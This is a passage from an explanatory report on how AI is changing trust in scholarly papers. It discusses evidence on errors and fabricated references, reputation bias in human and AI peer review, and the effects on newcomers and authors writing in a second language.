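| Measurement | Where it comes from | Can it show whether papers have become more reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust or concern | The Elsevier and Wiley surveys; the surgeons | No |
| Ratings of the same text with different information about AI | Akpinar and colleagues; Leysen and colleagues | No |
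| Referees' scores and publication | Kusumegi and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues | Only indirectly |
| Errors found in papers | MathArena's counterexamples; counts of fabricated references | Yes, for those kinds of error |

The evidence on errors is mixed. The fall in major errors reported by MathArena fits the optimistic view, though it is based on few papers. But the share of biomedical papers with fabricated references has risen roughly tenfold since 2023. Both trends can be real, since some mathematicians may now check theorems with AI while careless authors in other fields let AI write their bibliographies. Nobody appears to have measured whether papers as a whole contain more errors than before ChatGPT.

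The case for better-founded trust is strongest for theorems, because software can check a formal proof, although De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would object that an unreadable proof is of little use. Experimental papers have no equivalent check.

### Who loses when readers go by reputation

Saunders (2026) argues in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* that people go back to trusting names and records when vetting the work is impractical. Kusumegi and colleagues likewise expect editors and reviewers to rely more on authors' pedigree and affiliation, but they did not measure whether this has happened.

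Reputation had a large effect on peer review even before AI. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent referees the same finance paper but varied the author name shown. Of the referees who saw only a Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only a little-known co-author's name. AI reviewers can have a similar bias. Leysen and colleagues cite two studies in which AI reviewers rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions, though another audit did not find this.

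Newcomers lose most directly, because they have no track record. Suspicion of them has some basis, since Ginsparg told Singh that the rise in poor submissions to arXiv came mainly from new submitters. But a rule based on that pattern also blocks good newcomers, and arXiv requires prior acceptance for some papers, which newcomers lack. Independent researchers also have no institution behind them. Affiliation is an unreliable filter anyway, because alumni and hospital staff may also have institutional email addresses, and the chatbot that Ginsparg's son consulted advised using one.

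Authors writing in a second language gained the most from AI. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey of 816 researchers, found that non-native English speakers and junior researchers used language models more often and saw greater benefits in them. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated how many more preprints authors posted after adopting AI.

| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
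| Asian names, at institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| All authors | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. The table does not prove that AI caused the increase, because these authors chose when to start using it, and names and addresses are only a rough guide to a person's first language. The results are consistent with the idea that writing in English had held some authors back. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) also suggests that AI may lower language barriers, while making papers harder for non-specialists to read.

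Posting more preprints helps authors less if readers distrust the AI-polished prose that made the increase possible. Writing without AI may not protect these authors either. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, one reader first attributed a human-written abstract from before ChatGPT to a non-English speaker, then decided that a language model might have written it. At *Organization Science*, teams from non-English-speaking countries faced much higher desk rejection rates whether or not they used AI.

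Anonymous review would stop referees from judging papers by names. A mathematician without a reputation can also use Lean to check a proof, as Fukui did, but an unknown biologist has no equivalent and still needs someone to spend hours checking the paper.
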